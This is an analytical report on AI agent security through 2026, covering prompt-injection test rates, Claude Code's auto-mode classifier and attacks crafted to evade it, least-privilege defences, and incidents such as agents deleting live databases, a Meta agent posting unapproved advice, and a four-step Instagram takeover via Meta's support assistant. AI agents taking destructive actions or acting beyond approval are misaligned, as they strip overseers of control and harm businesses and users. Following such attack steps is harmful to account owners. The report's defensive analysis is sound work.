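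Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to hidden instructions varied widely by task, according to Anthropic's own results, reported by VentureBeat. In a coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

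### The tests of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve risky actions. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for switching most customers to auto mode in August. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps, so the evidence matters for office work too.

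One test compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed only 6 that testers had refused.

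The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, so real developers may be more careful. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many of them click without reading. OWASP suggests that users review every message before it goes out, but an employee who approves 80 routine emails a day will probably approve the malicious one as well.

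The classifier still missed 116 commands, or 11%. In another test, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding agent, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with automatic review on and 19.03% with full access.

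The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems. With the check off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about 2 in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. At that rate, a model without the check would get through 720 attempts without a failure about half the time. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker would tune them on the model the company uses.

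Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. Later that month, he reported that an independent researcher had got past the check.

### What zero in 720 means

A test with no successes limits how high the success rate could plausibly be, but it can't show that the rate is zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no successes. For 720 independent attempts, solving (1 − *p*)^720 = 0.05 gives a limit of 0.42%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

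However, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, rather than 720 different attacks. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the nine repeats add little information and the effective sample size is about 72. Solving (1 − *p*)^72 = 0.05 then gives an upper bound of 4.1%, about ten times the bound for 720 independent runs.

For a system that meets 1,000 attacks like the ones in the test, the lower of the two upper bounds allows for up to 4 successes and the higher one for up to 41. If the true rate were at either bound and attacks were independent, at least one success would be close to certain. The true rate could be far lower, but to show that the system had less than a 5% chance of any success across those 1,000 attacks, a tester would need about 58,000 independent attempts without a single successful attack.

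The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that repeated attempts are far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about 8 attempts, but they needed 200. Some scenarios must have been easy and others almost impossible. The competition showed the same pattern. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet attackers beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The bound near 4% is therefore the safer one for a company to use. If that bound is close to the truth, a few kinds of attack would work most of the time and the rest hardly ever, and an attacker who found one that worked could keep reusing it.

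If the 6,000 failed emails were independent, they would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.05%, but only for the sort of email that curious strangers send. No calculation of this kind covers attacks unlike those in the test.

### The newest models

Models have become much harder to mislead during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an automated test, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also dropped two older tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. For the previous generation, GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content and are the kind that threatens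 the office assistant.

The results of PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test of 22 models, are less reassuring. It gives models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and inserts attacks based on ones PromptArmor has found in real products. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are wide, and Gemini 4 Carbon's true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.6%. Choosing the wrong model can greatly increase the risk, since 91.4% of the attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded.

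The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much depends on the test:

| Who reported it | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated attacks | 3.77% |
| Anthropic | Coding agent with automatic review | 5.83% |
| Anthropic | Coding agent with full access | 19.03% |
| PromptArmor | Office tasks | 33.3% |

All three companies have something to gain from their results. OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker it tests them with, Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, and PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks on GPT-6 Astra, about 2 would succeed at OpenAI's rate and 76 at PromptArmor's. A company can't tell from these figures which rate is closer to its own, but even the lower one is too high to let the model have access to the customer export.

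### Lowering the odds or limiting the damage

Better training is the easiest defence for the customer. A company that moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would face about one-eighteenth as many successful attacks by OpenAI's measure, and less than a quarter as many by PromptArmor's, without giving up any of the assistant's functions. That improvement is clearly worth taking, but the company can't verify the new rate for itself and has no control over the remaining risk.

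Filters and classifiers use some extra computing and sometimes block legitimate work. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, though some of those refusals were presumably right. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it, but the agent clearly remains useful with the check in place. Willison is suspicious of vendors who say their filters catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until the filter misses it.

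No wording in an email can change fixed rules outside the model, so an attacker has to find an action that the rules permit. For example, Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. This stopped the model from opening an address it had made up to carry stolen data, but Willison describes how a researcher used the permission to follow links to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic then removed that permission. Engineers can close a gap like this permanently, whereas training against one attack may leave a reworded version working.

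*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system, which gives every tool and database a security label, tracks where information flows during a task, and then allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. It stopped every attack in the paper's tests, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. A rival system that isolates each tool lost up to 34% of task success and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases on tasks that needed several tools. So how much fixed rules interfere with an agent's work depends heavily on their design. The result also depends on trustworthy tools and correct labels, which may be too much to expect from companies that haven't reviewed their file permissions.

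David C recommends a simpler rule, which he credits to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to search the company's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it is reading a stranger's email. This rule would stop the attack on the office assistant, but it would also stop the assistant from reading a supplier's email and then looking up the matching contract, which is the kind of job people want it to do.

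The company can recover some of that usefulness by choosing its limits carefully. It could let the assistant send mail freely to the finance department and require approval for any new outside address. Most quotes would still reach finance within a minute, and the employee would see a few requests a week instead of dozens a day. People may well pay more attention to requests like these. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they show that people read what they are asked to approve when the decision seems to matter.

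## What has gone wrong so far

In the best-documented breaches so far, thieves took keys that companies had given to AI products, and agents deleted live systems during routine work. In one case, strangers got other people's accounts by asking a support assistant for them. None of these breaches needed hidden instructions, which get most of the researchers' attention.

### Stolen tokens

The case with the most victims began with Drift, a sales chatbot from the software company Salesloft. Drift talks to visitors on a company's website and sends the details of promising ones to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To do this, it needs an access token for each company's Salesforce system, and Salesloft stored those tokens on its own systems.

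Intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack*. They then got into Drift's cloud servers and copied the tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems, one after another. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's investigators found no flaw in Salesforce itself. Salesforce's servers returned the records because the tokens were valid.

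Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, published a detailed account of its breach. An intruder logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August with the stolen Drift credential. Over the next few days, the intruder counted the records, studied how the support team worked and checked how much data the system would release at once. On 17 August, the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare six days later.

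Most of the stolen text was contact details and routine correspondence. But people asking for technical help sometimes paste in passwords and keys, and Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruders mainly wanted those. Cloudflare searched the stolen cases, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, The Hacker News reported. They include Palo Alto Networks and Tenable, which both publish research on AI systems with excessive permissions. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the intruders also stole tokens for other services that customers could connect to Drift, including Slack and OpenAI, and used some to read email in a very small number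 of Google Workspace accounts.

Least privilege would have made many of the stolen tokens much less useful, though it would not have prevented their theft. Cloudflare used Drift to give website visitors a way to get in touch, a job that does not seem to have needed permission to export support cases in bulk. If the token had only allowed Drift to create new enquiries, the thieves would have found little to take. A company that wanted its chatbot to look up existing cases would have had to grant more access, but not enough to copy all of them in three minutes.

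The second big token theft reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, in April 2026. Vercel was not a customer of the startup Context.ai, but a Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for Context.ai's office suite. The suite's agents built presentations and spreadsheets, and could also act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let this grant apply to the company's Google Workspace.

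In March, an attacker broke into Context.ai's cloud servers. Context.ai noticed, hired investigators and shut the servers down, but only learned in April that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens as well. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, moved from there into the employee's Vercel account, and then into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark variables as "sensitive" so that nobody can read them back, but the ones the attacker got were not marked.

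Vercel says the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers and a small number of further accounts that it found later, but it gives no total. SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked* reported that someone had offered what they said was Vercel's data for $2 million, but an asking price on a criminal forum is a poor guide to what a breach cost. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after announcing it.

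Least privilege would probably have prevented this breach. If Vercel's settings had blocked broad grants to unapproved applications, the stolen token would have given access to little or nothing at the company. The later steps depended on other weaknesses, such as an employee's account that gave access to internal systems, and customer secrets that an intruder in those systems could decrypt. In their statements, Context.ai emphasises the employee's grant and Vercel's settings, while Vercel emphasises the break-in at Context.ai. Both are right, since the attack needed all three.

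### Whether these were AI breaches

Neither theft resulted from a language model malfunctioning. Nobody tricked Drift's chatbot, and the thieves didn't need to interact with it. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by a security company, argues that most customers saw Drift as just another approved application, even though the safety of their Salesforce records now depended on Salesloft's servers. A calendar plug-in would create the same kind of dependence on its vendor.

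Neither loss would have happened if the organisation's model had had no access, because without Drift or the office suite there would have been no token to steal. By that test, both cases fall within the risk. But in the Drift case, the thieves would almost certainly have got the same data if an ordinary program had held the token. A plain web form that sent enquiries to Salesforce could have had the same token, stored in the same place.

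The answer for Vercel is less clear. A conventional slide-making program has little reason to request access to everything, but an agent that acts across a user's applications does need wide permissions, or at least its makers can plausibly say it does. An employee who wants the agent to be useful has a reason to click "Allow All". The agent didn't cause the theft, but it helps explain why such a powerful token existed.

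These incidents are mostly ordinary token thefts from vendors that sell AI. They are good evidence that excess access makes a theft more damaging, but almost no evidence of how easily an attacker can misuse a language model. They also show that the number of AI breaches depends on what is counted. A survey of organisations could record the Salesloft break-in as 700 AI breaches, while an investigator counting causes would record one breach and might not classify it as an AI breach.

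### Agents' own mistakes

Errors by agents are more central to the problem, because the model's own output does the damage. The most disputed example is an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and re-create the environment" (quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

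Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only one of 39 regions and only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to an excerpt of the newspaper's report on Hacker News (a discussion site unrelated to The Hacker News), employees said the AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers involved didn't need a colleague's approval for the change, though they normally would. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". That is excess access, so Amazon's defence of its AI supports the case for limiting what AI can access.

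The extent of the model's contribution remains in dispute. As Amazon says, a tired engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. But most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it, and would know whom to ask. The instructions Kiro received aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was a strange response to them or roughly what someone had requested. Either way, narrower permissions or a second person's approval would probably have prevented the interruption.

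The same report described another outage linked to an AI tool. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both incidents were minor compared with the 15-hour outage in October 2025, when a bug in AWS's conventional automation software took ChatGPT and many other services offline.

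PocketOS, a much smaller company, suffered far more from a similar mistake. It makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent did this with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

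In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) report that an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. They say the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment and had run into a problem with a credential. Rental firms could no longer see their reservations. Computing reported a 30-hour outage in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, while Halamish and Tokarev say recovery took more than two days and PocketOS permanently lost some recent data. The recovery relied partly on a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere.

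Crane's account includes the line "It Confessed in Writing". A model can write a fluent explanation after a failure, but it generates that text the same way it generates any other, so the explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong. The agent's permissions are more informative. Work in a test environment doesn't require permission to delete live data, yet the agent must have had a credential that allowed it. If its credentials had worked only in the test environment, the deletion request would have failed.

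The PocketOS incident is the clearest case for least privilege so far. Crane blames Railway for letting one request delete the backups along with the data. That criticism is fair, because a backup that the same key can delete protects a company from a disk failure but not from a bad command.

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw the incident report. The colleague followed the advice, which was inaccurate, and as a result engineers had access for almost two hours to company and user data that they weren't entitled to see.

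Meta classed this as a Sev 1 incident, its second-highest severity level, although other security problems reportedly contributed to that rating (Privacy Guides, *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent*, 2026). There was reportedly no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, and a Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". The company also insisted that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" (quoted in Futurism, *Panic Stations*) and that the engineer who acted on the answer should have checked it.

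Restricting the data the agent could open would have made no difference, because it didn't open the exposed data. The only relevant permission it had beyond what it needed was the ability to post without asking. An approval step would have let the first engineer review the answer, but someone who has turned to an agent for help may not spot its mistakes. The exposure depended on the colleague's access, which was wide enough to make the data available to other staff. A chatbot with no access to anything could have given the same bad advice, so this is only marginally a case of an agent with too much access.

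### A vendor's count

To count such failures, Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases that mattered to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. Reported cases rose steeply from December 2025, after 27 in the previous eleven months.

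The total of 188 is less reliable than it looks. The categories in the study add up to 218, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They may also have counted one incident more than once, since three listed as separate each involved a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop. Some cases come from individual users' complaints on GitHub. One user said that Claude Code had deleted large parts of a Windows drive during 40 unattended minutes, and another said that it had moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between the user's own accounts. The study even includes robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers. Cyera sells protection against this kind of harm, so it benefits from a high count.

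Halamish and Tokarev list 65 deletions and 22 exposures of data or secrets. Part of that gap surely exists because deletions are easier to notice, as they acknowledge. A deleted database stops a business within seconds, while a leaked key may go unnoticed, and a company that does notice can replace it quietly. Still, blocking the agents' routes to the outside world would not have prevented the deletions.

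### Meta's support assistant

A model that serves the public is harder to secure, because anyone can give it instructions openly. In March 2026, Meta (2026) introduced a support assistant meant to solve users' account problems "from start to finish". It answered questions and could also act on some requests, at first on Facebook and later on Instagram.

A video that hackers released on Telegram, a messaging service, appeared to show how to steal an Instagram account with the assistant's help. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the steps:

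1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account owner's home town.
2. The attacker requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker told the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password.

Nothing in this exchange was hidden. The assistant could start a password reset and did so for people with no right to the account, which makes it a clear example of a confused deputy. The stolen accounts included the Obama White House's old account and one belonging to a senior member of the US Space Force.

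Meta notified the attorney general of Maine that at least 20,225 accounts were compromised, 30 of them in Maine, according to The Decoder. The attacks began in mid-April and lasted nearly seven weeks. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, so that a password alone opened the account, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered after a reset through the tool. TechYes' *Meta ai support chatbot exploit instagram accounts* (2026) quotes the company calling its count an "upper bound", though it is unclear whether this refers to the total or only to Maine. An intruder could have read the account's private messages and seen the owner's phone number and date of birth, but Meta said it didn't know whether anyone had.

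The known financial loss is small. The hackers claimed to have taken short account names with a combined resale value of more than $500,000. They had good reason to exaggerate, and the figure excludes the owners' losses and Meta's clean-up costs.

On 1 June, a Meta spokesman said "the issue that did happen has already been fixed". The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. In a letter to Maine, Meta attributed the failure to "a bug in a separate code path", as quoted in TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit*. The bug kept the recovery tool from checking whether the email address belonged to the account.

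If that explanation is complete, a better model would not have solved the problem. The check should have been in the ordinary software that carries out the reset, where nothing a user said to the assistant could have overridden it. A web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse. Even so, the assistant's designers had given it a tool that could send a reset code to any address.

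Limiting the tool to addresses already on file would have stopped this attack, but it would also have made the assistant useless to some of the people who most need help, those who have lost access to their old mailbox. The company needs some other proof of identity from them before it makes the reset tool available. The assistant therefore needed some of this power but not all of it, as with the office assistant's ability to send mail.

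Halamish and Tokarev also report a much larger exposure, saying that the customer-facing AI chatbot of Sears Home Services, an American home repair business, exposed 3.7 million customer records. However, in more detail, they describe a database or interface that anyone on the internet could open, containing customers' details and conversations. The failure there was in how the records were stored, and restricting the chatbot's tools would not have blocked access to the database.

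### Thefts by prompt injection

None of these companies lost data to hidden instructions, and none of the examples that Halamish and Tokarev describe is a theft by prompt injection. Researchers have demonstrated such thefts, but no breach that a victim has explained in public is confirmed to be one.

One explanation is that attackers have easier options. The thieves who took Drift's tokens could query hundreds of Salesforce systems directly, without having to find wording that would mislead a model. Companies' defences may also stop some injections.

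Outsiders would struggle to learn of a successful attack. The chat may show no trace of it, as in PromptArmor's demonstration, and the company's logs may record the agent's actions as an employee's. Even a company that knows what happened may not disclose it. The Kiro interruption and Meta's internal exposure became public because people talked to journalists or showed them documents. Vercel confirmed its breach after someone put the data up for sale, and the Instagram thieves advertised their method on Telegram. If a careful thief stole a customer list through an injected email, nobody would have a similar reason to disclose it.

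The sample is also tiny. Excluding Sears, where an open database was to blame, there are six main incidents. They certainly aren't a random sample of breaches, but even if they were, finding no injections among six would be compatible with injection causing up to 39% of all breaches. For now, the evidence that prompt injection is dangerous comes from tests and demonstrations, and too few real losses have been recorded to confirm the danger or rule it out.

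### Agents under test

In 2026, agents have also reached organisations that had never deployed them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test had got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Cyera, *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III*, 2026). Another agent under test reached WorkOS, which sells login software to companies. Neither victim could have protected itself by restricting its own agents, so these cases involve a different risk.

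### Whether any breach was major

The table sets the incidents against the two thresholds for a major breach, 100,000 people or $10 million in direct losses.

| Incident | Trigger | What happened | Known cost | Would least privilege have prevented it? | Major? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Token theft from a vendor | Thieves copied customer records, possibly from more than 700 organisations | No total known | Not the theft, but much of the loss | Almost certainly, if counted as one breach |
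| Amazon Kiro, December 2025 | Agent's error, according to the Financial Times; Amazon blames access settings | One service in one region failed for a reported 13 hours | No customer enquiries, according to Amazon | Probably | No |
| Meta's internal exposure, March 2026 | Agent's bad advice | Staff could open restricted data for almost two hours | No known misuse | Probably not | Unknown |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Token theft from a vendor | An attacker read some customers' keys and settings | No total known | Probably | Not on present evidence |
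| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent's error | The agent deleted the live database and its backups | At least 30 hours of disruption and some lost data | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Instagram accounts, April to June 2026 | Open requests to a support assistant | Hackers took over about 20,000 accounts | Account names allegedly worth over $500,000 | Yes, by limiting the reset tool | No, on Meta's count |
| Sears Home Services, reported by May 2026 | Open database | 3.7 million customer records were open to the public | No total known | No | Probably, but not through the chatbot's access |

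The Drift thefts easily pass the threshold of 100,000 people if counted as a single campaign. If thieves took data from 700 organisations, an average of 143 people's details from each would be enough to reach it. With only the 22 companies that had confirmed the theft by September 2025, the average would have to be about 4,500, which is still plausible for firms with many business customers. These averages don't show whether any one company's share reached 100,000 people, and Cloudflare's statement doesn't include a count.

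The Sears incident probably qualifies too, if the 3.7 million records belong to enough different people and someone opened them without permission. But a stolen token and an open database are old security problems. No known incident of a model misusing its own privileges has crossed either threshold.

Meta's internal exposure could be an exception. The company has billions of users, and two hours of access to the wrong table might have exposed the data of far more than 100,000 of them, but it isn't clear from the public accounts how many people's data was accessible or whether anyone looked at it.

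By Meta's count, the Instagram thefts affected about a fifth as many people as the threshold requires. To reach the financial threshold, losses would have had to average almost $500 per account, which seems far too high for most of them. Meta counted only the accounts' owners, but private messages also contain other people's information. If the intruders read conversations with just four other people in each account, without overlap between accounts, the thefts would have affected just over 100,000 people.

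## How likely a breach is and what it costs

Half a dozen public incidents are too few to give a breach rate. Companies that want a number often turn to IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which security teams use to justify their budgets, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). People cite the study for both the cost and the frequency of AI breaches, but it was not designed to measure frequency.

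### One in five breaches, not one in five companies

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, did the interviews, and IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the share as 21% (about 126 organisations), up from 13% a year earlier.

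Ponemon studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the figure doesn't mean that one company in five had an AI-related breach. Calculating a breach rate also requires knowing how many companies had no breach. If 2% of companies suffer a breach in a given year, the yearly rate for AI-related breaches is 21% of that, or 0.42%. If 20% of companies do, the rate is 4.2%, and IBM's figures are consistent with either.

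The rise from 13% to 21% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If more companies used AI than the year before, AI would be involved in more breaches even if each deployment were as safe as before. The category also covers more than agents. It includes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns from, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Neither requires the model to have access to anyone's email. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Some of these breaches may resemble the Drift thefts, but others probably have little to do with a model's privileges.

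IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives an average cost of $5.89 million for prompt injection attacks. Some organisations must therefore have told Ponemon that prompt injection had cost them money, although no victim has publicly confirmed a theft by prompt injection. The average can't be based on many cases, because the roughly 126 AI-related breaches were spread over several kinds of attack, and some victims may have misjudged the cause. Even so, it suggests that the public record is incomplete.

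### The 92% without access controls

The study's most repeated finding about AI is that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. By itself, this is weak evidence that missing controls lead to breaches. If 92% of the organisations without such a breach also lacked them, the breach rate would be the same with or without controls.

IBM also reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Of every 100 organisations in the study, 21 had an AI-related breach: about 2 of the 40 with controls and about 19 of the 60 without. Taken at face value, organisations without controls were nearly eight times as likely to report an AI-related breach (32% against 4%).

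That is a much better argument for access controls than the 92% alone, but it probably exaggerates their effect. The two figures may come from differently worded questions, and a manager whose AI system has just leaked data is unlikely to call its access controls "proper". The organisations without an AI-related breach had all suffered some other breach, so they don't represent companies in general. On the other hand, companies that don't use AI have no AI access controls and can't have an AI breach, so if the study included many of them, the gap among AI users would be wider.

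The previous year's figures are a further reason for caution. In the 2025 edition, 97% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls, according to Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. That share then fell to 92% while AI-related breaches became more common.

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* breaks down another headline figure from the 2026 report, that 68% of breached organisations lacked AI governance. That figure includes the 33% of breached organisations that were still writing their policies. The other 35% had none, down from 41% the year before.

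### Two million planted secrets

Surveys can count only the breaches that victims notice. *AI Agents in Production* (Bonner, 2026) reports research by the security company HiddenLayer in which 31% of organisations could not determine whether they had suffered a breach involving an agent.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published by the security company Dragos on 19 November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore describes getting around this problem by planting *canary tokens* in about two million AI prompts. A canary token is a fake secret that alerts its owner when someone tries to use it.

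*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Moore's team sent prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services between July and November. The secrets included keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, passwords and unique web addresses. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. If someone used one, he knew which provider had received it.

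Intruders broke into at least three companies that host AI models. In the largest breach, they stole around 200 Amazon keys during a few short periods in late October, along with every request sent in those periods. The earliest confirmed theft was in mid-July. None of the three companies knew about the intruders until Moore told them in November.

This matters for the office assistant because its model probably runs on another company's servers. When the assistant opens a contract, the text becomes part of the prompt, and an intruder at the hosting company can read it. Least privilege helps less here than against prompt injection, because the intruder sees only what the assistant opens, not everything it could open. Like the Drift case, this is an ordinary theft from a vendor, but it exposes whatever the customer's agent is reading.

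Some of the data leaked without a break-in. Many AI applications send prompts through brokers, which pass each one to a suitable provider, often the cheapest. Faisal reports that several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts through standard logging. One Chinese AI lab opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked to prevent the provider from collecting or keeping data. In response, the broker OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew its "zero data retention" label from 125 model endpoints, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

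The experiment doesn't give a useful breach rate. Thieves stole 200 keys from two million prompts, or one in 10,000, but the thefts came in bursts. A company that used an affected provider during a burst lost everything it sent, while most others lost nothing. The count also misses any thief who copied prompts without trying the keys. The experiment does show that intruders can read AI traffic for months without anyone noticing, so the shortage of publicly known breaches is less reassuring.

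### A rough ceiling on the rate

That shortage still limits how high the rate of major breaches can plausibly be. Suppose 10,000 large organisations have each run agents with wide access for a year, and no major breach through an agent's own privileges has become public. If every such breach became public, the same rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials would give an upper limit of about 0.03% a year. If only one in ten did, the limit would be about 0.3%, or up to 30 major breaches a year among those organisations.

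The 10,000 and the one in ten are both guesses. The calculation also covers only the past, when many agents were in pilots and people checked their actions. But if 5% of large companies already suffered a major breach of this kind each year, that would be about 500 companies, and anyone who believes this has to explain why those breaches stayed out of the news.

### Three forecasts for 2026

The best-known forecast is from the analyst firm Forrester, which predicted in 2025 that "an agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals" (*Predictions 2026*).

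With less than four weeks of the year left, only the first half of the forecast is known to have come true. It came true with the Instagram thefts, since Meta's support assistant was part of the failure on any reasonable reading, even if the bug was in separate code. The second half is unconfirmed because no company has publicly linked a dismissal to any of the year's incidents, although companies seldom announce why someone has left.

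Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported Forrester's forecast of a public breach as a forecast of "a publicly disclosed data breach". PocketOS lost its live database, but no outsider is known to have seen the contents, so the case fits "public breach" better than "data breach". Forrester's own explanation mentions damage to the "integrity or availability" of data, which suggests that the case would count. The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, according to a timeline summarised by tl;dr sec, but it was running in a test, which most people wouldn't call a deployment.

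Simon Willison predicted that there would be "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. He was alluding to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had kept flying with a known fault. In August, Willison wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year, and no such disaster has happened so far. The nearest case involving a coding agent is the incident at PocketOS, but that was a small company, it recovered most of its data and there was no attacker. The Vercel breach was larger, but it began with an office suite, not a coding agent.

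Willison never said how big a disaster would have to be, so whether PocketOS qualifies depends on how readers interpret his analogy. They could count it if they take the analogy to mean a failure that experts had warned about, but an event that shocks the whole industry would have to be far bigger.

The credit-reporting company Experian made the boldest forecast. It called AI agents the next frontier for fraud and cybercrime, and predicted that this "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches", as Insurance Journal quotes it. Because of the word "may", no result could refute the forecast. Experian was also thinking mainly of criminals' agents attacking a company's agents, so the forecast mixes the risk from criminals' agents with the risk from a company's own.

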